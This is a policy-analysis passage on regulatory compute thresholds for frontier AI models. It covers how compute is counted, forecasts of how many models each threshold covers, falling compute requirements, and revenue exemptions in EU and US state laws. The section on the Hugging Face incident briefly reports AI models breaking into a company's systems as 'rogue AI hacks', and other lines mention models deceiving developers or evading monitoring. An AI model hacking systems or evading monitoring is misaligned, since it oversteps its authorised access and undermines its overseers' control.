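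California and New York count the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it to favour the successful ones. Each attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, even when it fails. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts, they would add 8 × 10^24 operations, not counting those used to adjust the model. Neither state's definition mentions discarded runs or synthetic data, which is training material written by a model.

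Under the Commission's guidelines, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters when checking a model against the 10^23 threshold. For the 10^25 threshold, they generally count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities.

| Activity | Treatment at the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|
| Main training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts |
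| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away | Counts |
| Training models whose weights the developer merged into the final one | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count |
| Experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something | Does not count |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs then taught the new model | Does not count |
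| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count |
| Safety evaluations and red-teaming | Does not count |

Leaving out evaluations is sensible because, if they counted, a developer just below the threshold could avoid new duties by testing less. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a similar exemption for all work that only reduces risks to society. Because safety training can also make a model more capable, the paper would require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that others can audit.

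Casper and colleagues disagree with excluding parent models when counting a model's training compute. Training a model on another model's outputs, called distillation, can transfer much of the stronger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs were used to train DeepSeek-V3.

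Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and some of its 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic. The developer produced them by having the 400-billion-parameter model generate 5 trillion tokens and keeping the best. Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, so this step took 4 × 10^24 operations.

| What the developer counts | Total | Position relative to 10^25 |
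|---|---|---|
| Training the new model | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| The same, plus writing the synthetic text | 1.03 × 10^25 | Just above |
| The same, plus training the model that wrote it | 4.6 × 10^25 | Far above |

Under the EU guidelines, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 if the synthetic text is private and 6.3 × 10^24 if it is publicly accessible. Publishing the text would therefore bring the unchanged model back below the threshold. Even if the text stayed private, the developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 within the 30 percent margin. Casper and colleagues would use the highest total if the developer had trained both models itself.

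Discarded runs can matter just as much. A company might train three versions of the 70-billion-parameter model and release the best one. The three runs together would use 1.9 × 10^25 operations, a third of them for the released model. The Commission would probably exclude the two rejected versions if they taught the company nothing except what to avoid. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends excluding discarded branches. Casper and colleagues would count all three, because choosing among several trained models is one way to get a better one, and because companies would otherwise have a reason to shift work into exempt categories.

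But counting everything is also difficult, because a large laboratory's experiments contribute to many models at once and nobody can neatly divide them up. Casper and colleagues therefore accept reasonable estimates. They would also leave out freely available models and data from other developers, partly because the compute behind them is often unknown. They suggest still counting a developer's own recent releases, perhaps those from the previous six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model, resume training the next day and start its count again from zero. The Commission has a separate rule for companies that modify another developer's model, based on a third of the original compute.

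These choices hardly affect a model trained with 10^27 operations, which exceeds every threshold whichever method is used. They matter most to developers whose training compute is at most a few times above or below a threshold, who also have the strongest reason to choose the lower figure.

### How many models each line will cover

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) estimated how quickly that number would grow. When it was published, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26.

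They first projected the world's total AI computing. One estimate put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while past growth in training compute suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight to get a rate of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed developers would use 40 percent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to research.

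Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, based on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in a public database of notable AI systems. The split was stable from year to year. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They assumed that the largest model of each future year would take between 5 and 50 percent of that year's total. They then drew simulated models of each size until these had used up the available compute, and counted how many were above each compute threshold.

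*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) followed a month later from Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the database Kumar and Manning used. The paper first projects the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training. It then estimates how many notable models will appear each year and how their compute will compare with that run.

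| Forecast | Line | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms. If Epoch AI's central estimate grows at a steady rate between its two dates, it reaches about 118 models at the end of 2028, which is higher than Kumar and Manning's 81 but well within their range. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Both also assume that training runs will keep growing quickly, so they would be too high if developers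 relied more on efficiency.

The number of models that a regulator will supervise could differ from both forecasts. The forecasts may be too high because some models above the line will never be on sale in Europe or the United States. They may be too low because the database contains only notable models, and Epoch AI counts all the versions that a developer makes from one main training run as a single model. The database is especially incomplete for smaller models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, the EU's lower line, but only 156 met its criteria for notability.

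### The workload for regulators

The EU unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). At 24 person-weeks for each thorough test, all 36 people could test about 69 models a year if they did nothing else for 46 weeks. But they also have to read notifications, follow up on incidents and investigate developers that have not complied.

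The EU makes developers responsible for testing, so the unit does not need to repeat every test. Someone still has to judge whether a developer's tests were good enough, and there is no agreed standard for doing so. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff have since updated. A developer that met such standards would be legally presumed to have complied.

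A fixed compute threshold also creates work for the Commission, whose staff could spend much of their time lifting duties from the models that probably matter least. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those improve, more of the models just above 10^25 will be far behind them, and their developers will have better grounds to contest the classification. The Commission must hear the developer before it rejects a claim, and it must give reasons for each decision.

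Regulators could hire more people. Under New York's law, large frontier developers pay the cost of running the office that supervises them, so its budget need not depend on the state's general funds. Regulators could also supervise companies instead of individual models, since one developer often releases many similar models under the same safety policies. The Commission already does this to some extent by treating everything a developer builds from one main training run as the same model.

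Regulators could instead raise the threshold. France and Germany have pushed for the EU to do so, to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April 2026 it had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

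The federal FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds at least every two years, but officials could only raise them. They would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Those advances are a reason to lower a threshold, which only Congress could do.

A relative threshold would rise automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold at one tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, and found that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable number close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues recommend. But a model could then lose its legal status because of another company's training run. The 400-billion-parameter model would fall below the threshold as soon as another company used more than 3.6 × 10^26 operations, even though its abilities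 and any danger they posed would not have changed.

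## Capable models below the compute line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow, but it also misses more of the models that warrant testing. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a model below the threshold can now do things that once required a training run above it.

### How quickly the required compute falls

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch AI paper, combines many benchmarks into one scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The researchers compared these scores with estimates of training compute to distinguish gains due to more compute from gains due to better methods. They found that each year, developers need about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same level of ability.

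If an ability takes C₀ operations today, the compute needed after t years is therefore:

> C(t) = C₀ ÷ 6^t

An ability that needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost of the training run would fall from about $112 million to $19 million and then to $3 million. A thorough safety test has a recurring cost of $231,000, which would go from 0.2 percent of the training cost to about 7 percent over the two years.

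Other estimates of the yearly gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold, which makes a large difference to how long a threshold stays useful.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
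| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The 3-fold estimate comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, which looked mainly at pretraining, the main training run before any fine-tuning. The two highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It fits a line through models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. Its figures also include the gains from training after pretraining.

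A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute, so almost any later model of similar ability looks like a great advance. This is a good reason not to use the 60-fold figure as a measure of research progress. It matters less for a legal threshold, because if the first model to reach a dangerous ability used compute wastefully, later developers can reach that ability with far less.

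Small developers may also gain less than the averages suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, has a larger advantage over the older design at larger scales. An efficiency gain measured on the biggest training runs might overstate what a developer can do with a hundredth of the compute. All these estimates also use general benchmarks, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws, could fall faster or slower than they suggest.

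### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer answers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can be extremely cheap. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 800,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all, and a developer uses them to fine-tune a model with 30 billion parameters:

> Writing the solutions: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) = 3.2 × 10^21
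>
> Training on them once: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) = 7.2 × 10^20

Distillation takes a total of 3.9 × 10^21 operations. If the developer originally trained the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens, that training took 2.7 × 10^24 operations, so distillation adds about 0.15 percent.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek did something similar in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples prepared largely with its R1 model. One of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 percent on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. But a small model cannot copy answers that the larger one refuses to give, so distillation from a well-guarded commercial model probably spreads general reasoning more easily than knowledge of weapons.

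Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's ability a lot without a better pretraining run. Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic did not test all the models under the same settings, so the three-point gap between the first two Sonnets may mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

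Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its own index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with these changes causing the acceleration, but does not prove that they did. Reinforcement learning can also require a lot of compute, and its operations count towards the legal total, so a developer that relies on it heavily enough will eventually cross the line.

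Computing done when a model is used does not count toward the line. In the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests, agents solved more tasks when they had 50 million tokens to use. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, generating 50 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, around a millionth of what it takes to train such a model on 15 trillion tokens. A user can therefore get more out of a model after its developer has added up the training compute.

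An attacker's costs can fall by less than training compute does. A reasoning model may reach a given score after a cheaper training run but use many more tokens on each answer, and an attacker who makes thousands of attempts has to pay for all those tokens.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published the strongest evidence so far that a leading model can stay below the American threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of ability. Many used "considerably less", according to a company statement quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the same post, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the total includes reinforcement learning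 and other later training.

Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and "most" allows for the strongest to be above the line. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that several earlier Opus models had used less. If he is right, the threshold covers Anthropic's best models but misses some that were close behind or briefly ahead.

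The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased models in Anthropic's charts, the latest of which scored well above Fable 5.2. Their training compute could be above or below 10^26.

Outsiders cannot easily check these numbers because laboratories keep their training compute secret. Anthropic has a reason to understate its compute, since it benefits from looking efficient. But it used the disclosure to argue for a lower threshold that would bring more of its own models under regulation, so it is less likely to have understated the numbers to escape the law.

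Under California's law, a company with enough revenue needs a safety framework if it has trained even one model above 10^26. But it must publish a report on a new model only if that model is a frontier model. Anthropic would have no duty to publish one for a Claude model below the line, however capable the model was. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company could lawfully skip them.

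A small laboratory might not match these models just by renting the same number of chips. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, Anthropic found its methods through experiments whose compute is not counted in the total for any one training run, and McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation for AI research. Still, methods spread as researchers publish papers and change jobs. Once a small laboratory knows them, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would cost it about $56 million in chip rental at $2 per chip-hour, and the revenue line may also exempt it from the heavier duties.

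### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a reason not to rely on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. According to IT之家, he said that doing so had left the incident outside regulation.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. The public evidence does not clearly show that the model's compute was the reason, because the threshold also concerns harm. Under the statute, loss of control of a frontier model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody could fall outside these definitions even if the model had used 10^27 operations.

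McCandlish may have had unpublished information about the models involved, but he also said that Anthropic does not know how other developers train their models. Unless OpenAI publishes the training compute of the models involved, the incident is better evidence that California set a high threshold for harm than that it set the compute line in the wrong place.

### What small models can do

Much smaller models may also be dangerous. Prateek Puri, a researcher at RAND, argues that policies built around large amounts of compute leave serious gaps. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) calls models with fewer than 30 billion parameters "low-compute" because people can increasingly run them on cheap hardware. Parameter count measures a model's size, not its training compute, but nearly all such models also fall below the legal compute thresholds. A model with 30 billion parameters would need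 about 56 trillion training tokens to reach even 10^25 operations.

Puri downloaded benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each of five score thresholds between 30 and 50 percent, he took the models that had exceeded it by a given date and calculated the 25th percentile of their sizes. By this measure, the size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year.

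None of the six tests measures a dangerous ability, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to do well on them. The measure also depends on what people upload. Once a good small model passes a given score, hobbyists may upload hundreds of variants, which would lower the figure without any further progress. The data are also old for late 2026, since the newest Meta Llama model in the comparison is version 3.3.

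The second half of the study estimates how much computing power an attacker would need to run a model for harmful campaigns. Puri started from real cases, such as automated disinformation around the Brexit vote and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. He broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio and measured the computation needed to generate each piece on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. He then ran many simulations, varying uncertain quantities such as message length or image resolution.

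A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle most of the resulting range. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the upper estimates for every campaign. Ordinary business and research uses, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls, needed more compute than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore disrupt much legitimate work.

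The simulations show that compute would not stop an attacker, but not that the campaigns would succeed. Puri says it is not yet fully proven that models of this size are good enough to carry them out, though he cites some experiments with people that suggest they are. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people identified faces made by a much smaller model only about 60 percent of the time, slightly better than chance.

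So the danger is probably real for fraud, fake images and propaganda, which do not require an especially capable model. Those harms are serious but mostly different from the catastrophic risks that California's law covers. The study does not test whether a 30-billion-parameter model could help someone make a virus or break into a well-defended network.

### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported California's law, it described a compute threshold of 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. This implies that a fair number of Claude models fall between the two thresholds.

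In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and hurt startups.

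The available forecasts do not support the strongest version of this objection. The top of Kumar and Manning's range is about 300 models above 10^25 operations worldwide by the end of 2028, and many of these will come from the same few companies. Most startups build products on other companies' models and never train one of this size. But Sacks said "eventually", and a training run of that size already costs only about $11 million in chip rental. If chips keep getting cheaper, many more startups will be able to afford one.

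The bill's reach depends as much on how it counts compute as on where it sets the line. If the compute used to train an original model counts toward a startup's fine-tuned version, the law could cover hundreds of companies that have done almost no training themselves. A revenue line like California's would spare most of them the heavier duties, but it would also exempt the small laboratories that a lower compute line could bring in.

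Safety advocates criticised the bill for a different reason. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act. The draft would require officials to go to court to block a dangerous model, would not require outside evaluators to hold a licence, and would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It could therefore cover more models than the state laws while making it harder for anyone to act on a bad test result. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws.

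Lowering the line also works only for a limited time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a model that just crosses 10^25 today could have an equally capable successor below that line almost at once, and a model that needs 10^26 today could have one in 15 months. Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10^24, but a training run of that size costs only about $1.1 million, so a thorough safety test would add about a fifth to the bill.

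California's Department of Technology must recommend each year any updates to the definitions in the state's AI law, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only advise, so a new threshold would need a new law. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, says in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier". People who want few companies covered and people who want every dangerous model covered can therefore both support changing the threshold, while disagreeing about whether to raise or lower it.

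The California governor's November 2026 proposal, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, goes much further. It recommends baseline safety standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If applied literally, the proposal would make the compute line unimportant for basic duties, but it would also extend the cost of testing to companies that earn almost nothing. The legislature would have to decide how demanding the baseline should be.

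### Triggers other than compute

Researchers anticipated many of these problems. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds would probably fail to identify dangerous models. She preferred adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk. In the same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter for selecting models to examine more closely, but not as the sole basis for deciding what safeguards they need.

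Anthropic's disclosure supports Hooker's criticism of a fixed line at 10^26 operations. It weakens Heim and Koessler's position less, since a filter can still work with many harmless models above the line as long as few dangerous ones are below it. Some models at or near the frontier now fall below 10^26. A filter at 10^25 probably still works for the leading laboratories, though not for small or distilled models. Setting the threshold at one tenth of the largest training run would not solve the problem either, because if another company trained a model with 10^27 operations, the line would return to 10^26, above most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

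Each alternative has its own gap.

| Trigger | When a developer knows it applies | Models it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient and distilled models |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Models that improve mainly through reinforcement learning |
| Results of capability tests | After testing | Models that nobody tests, or tests well |
| Number of users | After release | New models, and private copies of open-weight ones |
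| Company revenue or staff | Before training | Models from small laboratories |
| Rank among developers | When someone compares them | Models behind the leaders |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on shared limits based on pretraining loss. He wanted to slow the development of powerful models, but a law could use the same measure to require tests. Loss is a better measure than a count of operations because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. But laboratories measure loss on different data, and the three Claude Sonnet models show how much ability can change while loss stays the same. Loss can also fall without a matching gain in ability. According to Radar Digital, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, while gains on measures of the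 models' abilities did not speed up as much.

The number of users is a better guide to harms that grow as more people use a model, such as bad medical advice. The EU AI Act includes it among the criteria for designating a model below the compute line, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users does little to show whether one user could do catastrophic damage.

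Two California proposals would do little about a small laboratory with a dangerous model. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists criteria such as a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 AI employees and training compute above 10^26, and adds a separate requirement about the abilities of the company's systems. Almost all of these criteria describe a large company. The other proposal would limit how much computing power laboratories can use on AI that improves itself, but it targets only the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*.

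Bommasani and colleagues preferred training compute to other measures of a developer's costs, but for most purposes they recommended combining it with other measures. They thought thresholds based on test results and real-world effects were promising but hard to put into practice. Kaplan also proposes considering several measures together, including a finished model's abilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems is done by AI.

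A trigger based on capability would match the law's purpose most closely, but it is circular because a developer must test a model to learn whether the law requires a test. It also fits badly with California's rules for revising its definitions. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology considers whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two and fairly well on the third. A capability test can't give an answer before training, and outsiders can verify its result only if they have access to the model.

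Public benchmark scores could partly solve this problem. Independent companies already run general benchmarks on most notable models. A law could require a safety evaluation for any model whose general score exceeds that of a model known to be dangerous. Developers would not have to pay for the initial benchmarking, and an efficient model would not be exempt just because its training used little compute. But the score would usually arrive after release, which is too late for an open-weight model, and a model trained narrowly on biology might be dangerous without having a high general score.

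Another option is to test in two stages. Suppose a low compute line covers 200 models. Quick tests at $10,600 each would cost $2.1 million. If 20 of the models showed worrying results, thorough tests of those at $231,000 each would add $4.6 million, for a total of $6.7 million. Thorough tests of all 200 would cost about $46 million. But a developer whose quick test finds nothing saves about $220,000, so it has a good reason not to look very hard. Someone other than the developer would have to run the quick test, or at least check how well the developer ran it.

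## Exemptions for smaller companies

A safety test costs about the same for a large company as for a small one. A $2 million testing bill is 20 percent of annual revenue for a firm that makes $10 million a year, and 0.02 percent for one that makes $10 billion. American lawmakers have therefore added company-size thresholds to their compute thresholds, so that a small firm that trains a frontier model has lighter duties than a large one.

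| Yearly revenue | $2 million bill | Thorough test, recurring cost of $231,000 | Minimal test, $10,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| $100 million | 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.0001% |

Testing costs grow a little with company size, because large developers release more models and each release needs its own tests. But a large developer can use one set of new questions, or one laboratory trial, for several models. The burden on a small company looks heavier when the cost is compared with profit instead of revenue. A firm with $10 million in revenue and a 10 percent profit margin would need two years of profit to pay $2 million for testing, and many startups have no profit and pay for everything with investors' money.

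### When an exemption makes sense

On a simple cost-benefit view, a law should exempt a company if testing would cost more than the harm it would probably prevent:

> Exempt if C > q × e × H

C is the cost of testing, and q is the chance that the model would cause serious harm if nobody tested it. Testing removes a share e of that risk, because the developer fixes the problem or holds the model back. H is the size of the harm in dollars.

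For many products, harm grows with sales. Suppose a faulty product does damage equal to twice the maker's yearly revenue, the chance of a fault is 10 percent, and testing halves the risk. Testing then prevents expected harm equal to a tenth of yearly revenue. If testing costs $2 million, it is worthwhile for any company with revenue above $20 million, and a law could sensibly exempt companies below that.

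The rule gives no revenue cutoff when harm does not depend on revenue. A model that helps someone cause a $1 billion disaster does the same damage whether its developer earns $10 million or $10 billion. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent and testing halves it, testing prevents $5 million of expected harm, so every developer should run a $2 million test. If the chance is 0.1 percent, testing prevents only $500,000, and the rule exempts every developer from that test, including the largest. A $2 million test is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 1 in 500, and a $231,000 test if it lowers it by at least about 1 in 4,300.

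Company size could still matter indirectly, because small firms may build weaker models, which would lower q for them. But a law can use compute or test results as more direct measures of a model's strength. A size exemption makes more sense for everyday harms, which grow with the number of users, than for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A better argument for exempting small firms is that the cost of testing might close them. Suppose a firm's products and the competition it provides are worth $50 million to everyone else, and a $2 million testing bill has a 20 percent chance of closing it. The expected loss from closure is $10 million, which brings the total cost of requiring the test to $12 million. Testing would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so exempting the firm is better than making it pay for testing. But if someone else paid the $2 million, the firm would survive and the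 public would still avoid that harm. The risk of closure is therefore a reason to help small firms pay for testing, and it supports an exemption only if nobody will provide that help.

Small firms also have less reason to test voluntarily. A company with $10 million in assets can lose at most $10 million, even if it causes a $1 billion disaster. In the example with a 1 percent chance of disaster, a $2 million test would reduce such a company's expected losses by only about $50,000, so it would not test willingly. A company that could pay for the whole disaster would save $5 million, so it has a good reason to test even without a law. An exemption by size therefore exempts the companies least likely to test on their own.

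### Why firms stay just below a line

When duties begin all at once at a revenue threshold, a company near the threshold has a reason to stay below it. Suppose that crossing a $500 million threshold adds $2 million a year in costs, and that the company keeps 20 percent of any extra revenue as profit. It would need $10 million in extra revenue to cover those costs. A company on course for $505 million would make $1 million in profit from the last $5 million of sales but pay $2 million in added costs, so it would do better to stop at $500 million or delay a few contracts until the next year.

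A company's incentive to keep its revenue below the exemption threshold depends on how large the new cost is relative to that threshold. If the threshold is $500 million, only companies within about 2 percent of it would gain by holding back growth. If it is $5 million, a company facing the same cost would have an incentive to hold back unless it could triple its revenue.

*More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post written while California's bill was pending, cites France's fifty-employee threshold as one that distorts how firms grow. Economists have also found unusually many listed American companies just below several thresholds in securities law. The post adds that a size threshold can favour large companies that outsource regulated work to smaller, exempt ones. A large company might pay an independent laboratory to train a model for it. California's definition counts the revenue of affiliates,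 so a company can't get under the threshold by splitting itself in two, but an independent laboratory would not count as its customer's affiliate.

A testing duty that rises with revenue would remove the jump. A law could require each developer to spend 0.4 percent of its revenue on testing, up to the full cost of $2 million, which a developer would reach at $500 million in revenue. A firm with $10 million in revenue would then spend $40,000. That would buy several minimal tests but nothing close to a thorough one, so a gradual duty works only if minimal tests are worth having.

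### The $500 million line in three states

At the start of July 2025, California's SB 53 applied its main duties to anyone who had trained a model above the bill's compute threshold, whatever their revenue. That month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September legislators had raised it to $500 million. The committee listed the increase among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

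The cost of testing alone hardly explains why the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. Even the most expensive test budget, $2.5 million with a laboratory trial, is 2.5 percent of revenue at the lower threshold and 0.5 percent at the higher one. That expense would hurt a company with $100 million in revenue but would rarely put it out of business. The higher threshold exempted companies that could probably have met the requirements.

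The July version would also have required the state attorney general to send the legislature a proposal promptly after finding that developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The office could not have extended the law to those companies on its own. Legislators later removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer and substituted yearly advice from the Department of Technology.

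A developer that crosses the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold still has some duties in California. Besides the short report on each new model, it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and the law protects staff who work on safety incidents if they report certain dangers. It doesn't have to write a framework or send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

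Enforcement is also weaker for these developers. An analysis from the California Legislature describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large frontier developers. New York's amended act uses similar wording, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident in either state would break the law, but neither penalty clause sets a fine for smaller developers.

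New York and Illinois copied California's revenue threshold. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the definitions in all three states are materially identical. Both newer laws require developers, including those below the threshold, to report an incident within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. Both also charge the regulator's costs only to large frontier developers. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

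The states' matching definitions keep costs down. Latham & Watkins expects that a company already complying with California's and New York's laws will need only modest changes to comply with most of Illinois's. The main exception is the yearly audit. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after the start of 2028 must begin one within 90 days. The law firm expects few auditors to have both the required expertise in frontier models and financial independence from the developer, which would probably keep the price high at first. A company just above the threshold would have less revenue to pay that price than any other covered company.

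A threshold based on the previous year's revenue also takes effect late for a fast-growing company. If a laboratory earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Until then, it could release several very capable models under only the lighter duties.

Revenue from any business counts toward the $500 million threshold. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above that amount in 2024. Any of them that trained its own frontier model would take on the heavier duties. According to the post, nearly all of them will probably license someone else's model instead because that is far cheaper, so the threshold affects few companies in practice.

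### Two tiers in the federal bill

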